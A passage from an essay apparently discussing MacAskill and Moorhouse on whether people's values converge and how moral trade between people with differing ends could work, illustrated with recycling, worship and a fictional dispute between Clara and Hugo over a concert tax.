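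Other readers said that after reflecting they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's ends closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old who is sure that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. The warning is fair, but some childhood friendships last, and the comparison doesn't show how many do.

### Living with different ends

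People who never agree about ends may still find a settlement that suits them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a settlement is a likelier route to a very good future than agreement. They imagine one person who cares a lot about recycling and another who cares a lot about litter. If each agrees to do what the other wants, both will think the world has improved. Similarly, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members have both. It can be harder to strike a bargain with someone whose ends are similar. Two people who both think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

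Such bargains show one way to "live and let live", in Robbins's phrase, but they have limits. A majority may ban what a minority values most. Somebody who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays him, which leaves her worse off than if he had never existed. And if everybody wants as much as possible of the same resources, there is less to gain from trade.

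Clara and Hugo could also try a bargain in which she accepts the concert tax and he gives up fining people who waste their talents. Both might prefer this to losing on the issue they care about more, and neither would have to give up a belief about what the state may do. But Clara thinks the tax wrongs the people who pay it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention someone who thinks a trade would make the world better but still thinks it wrong to make it. If Clara feels that way about other people's money, she will turn Hugo down, even though she expects the bargain to make the town freer.
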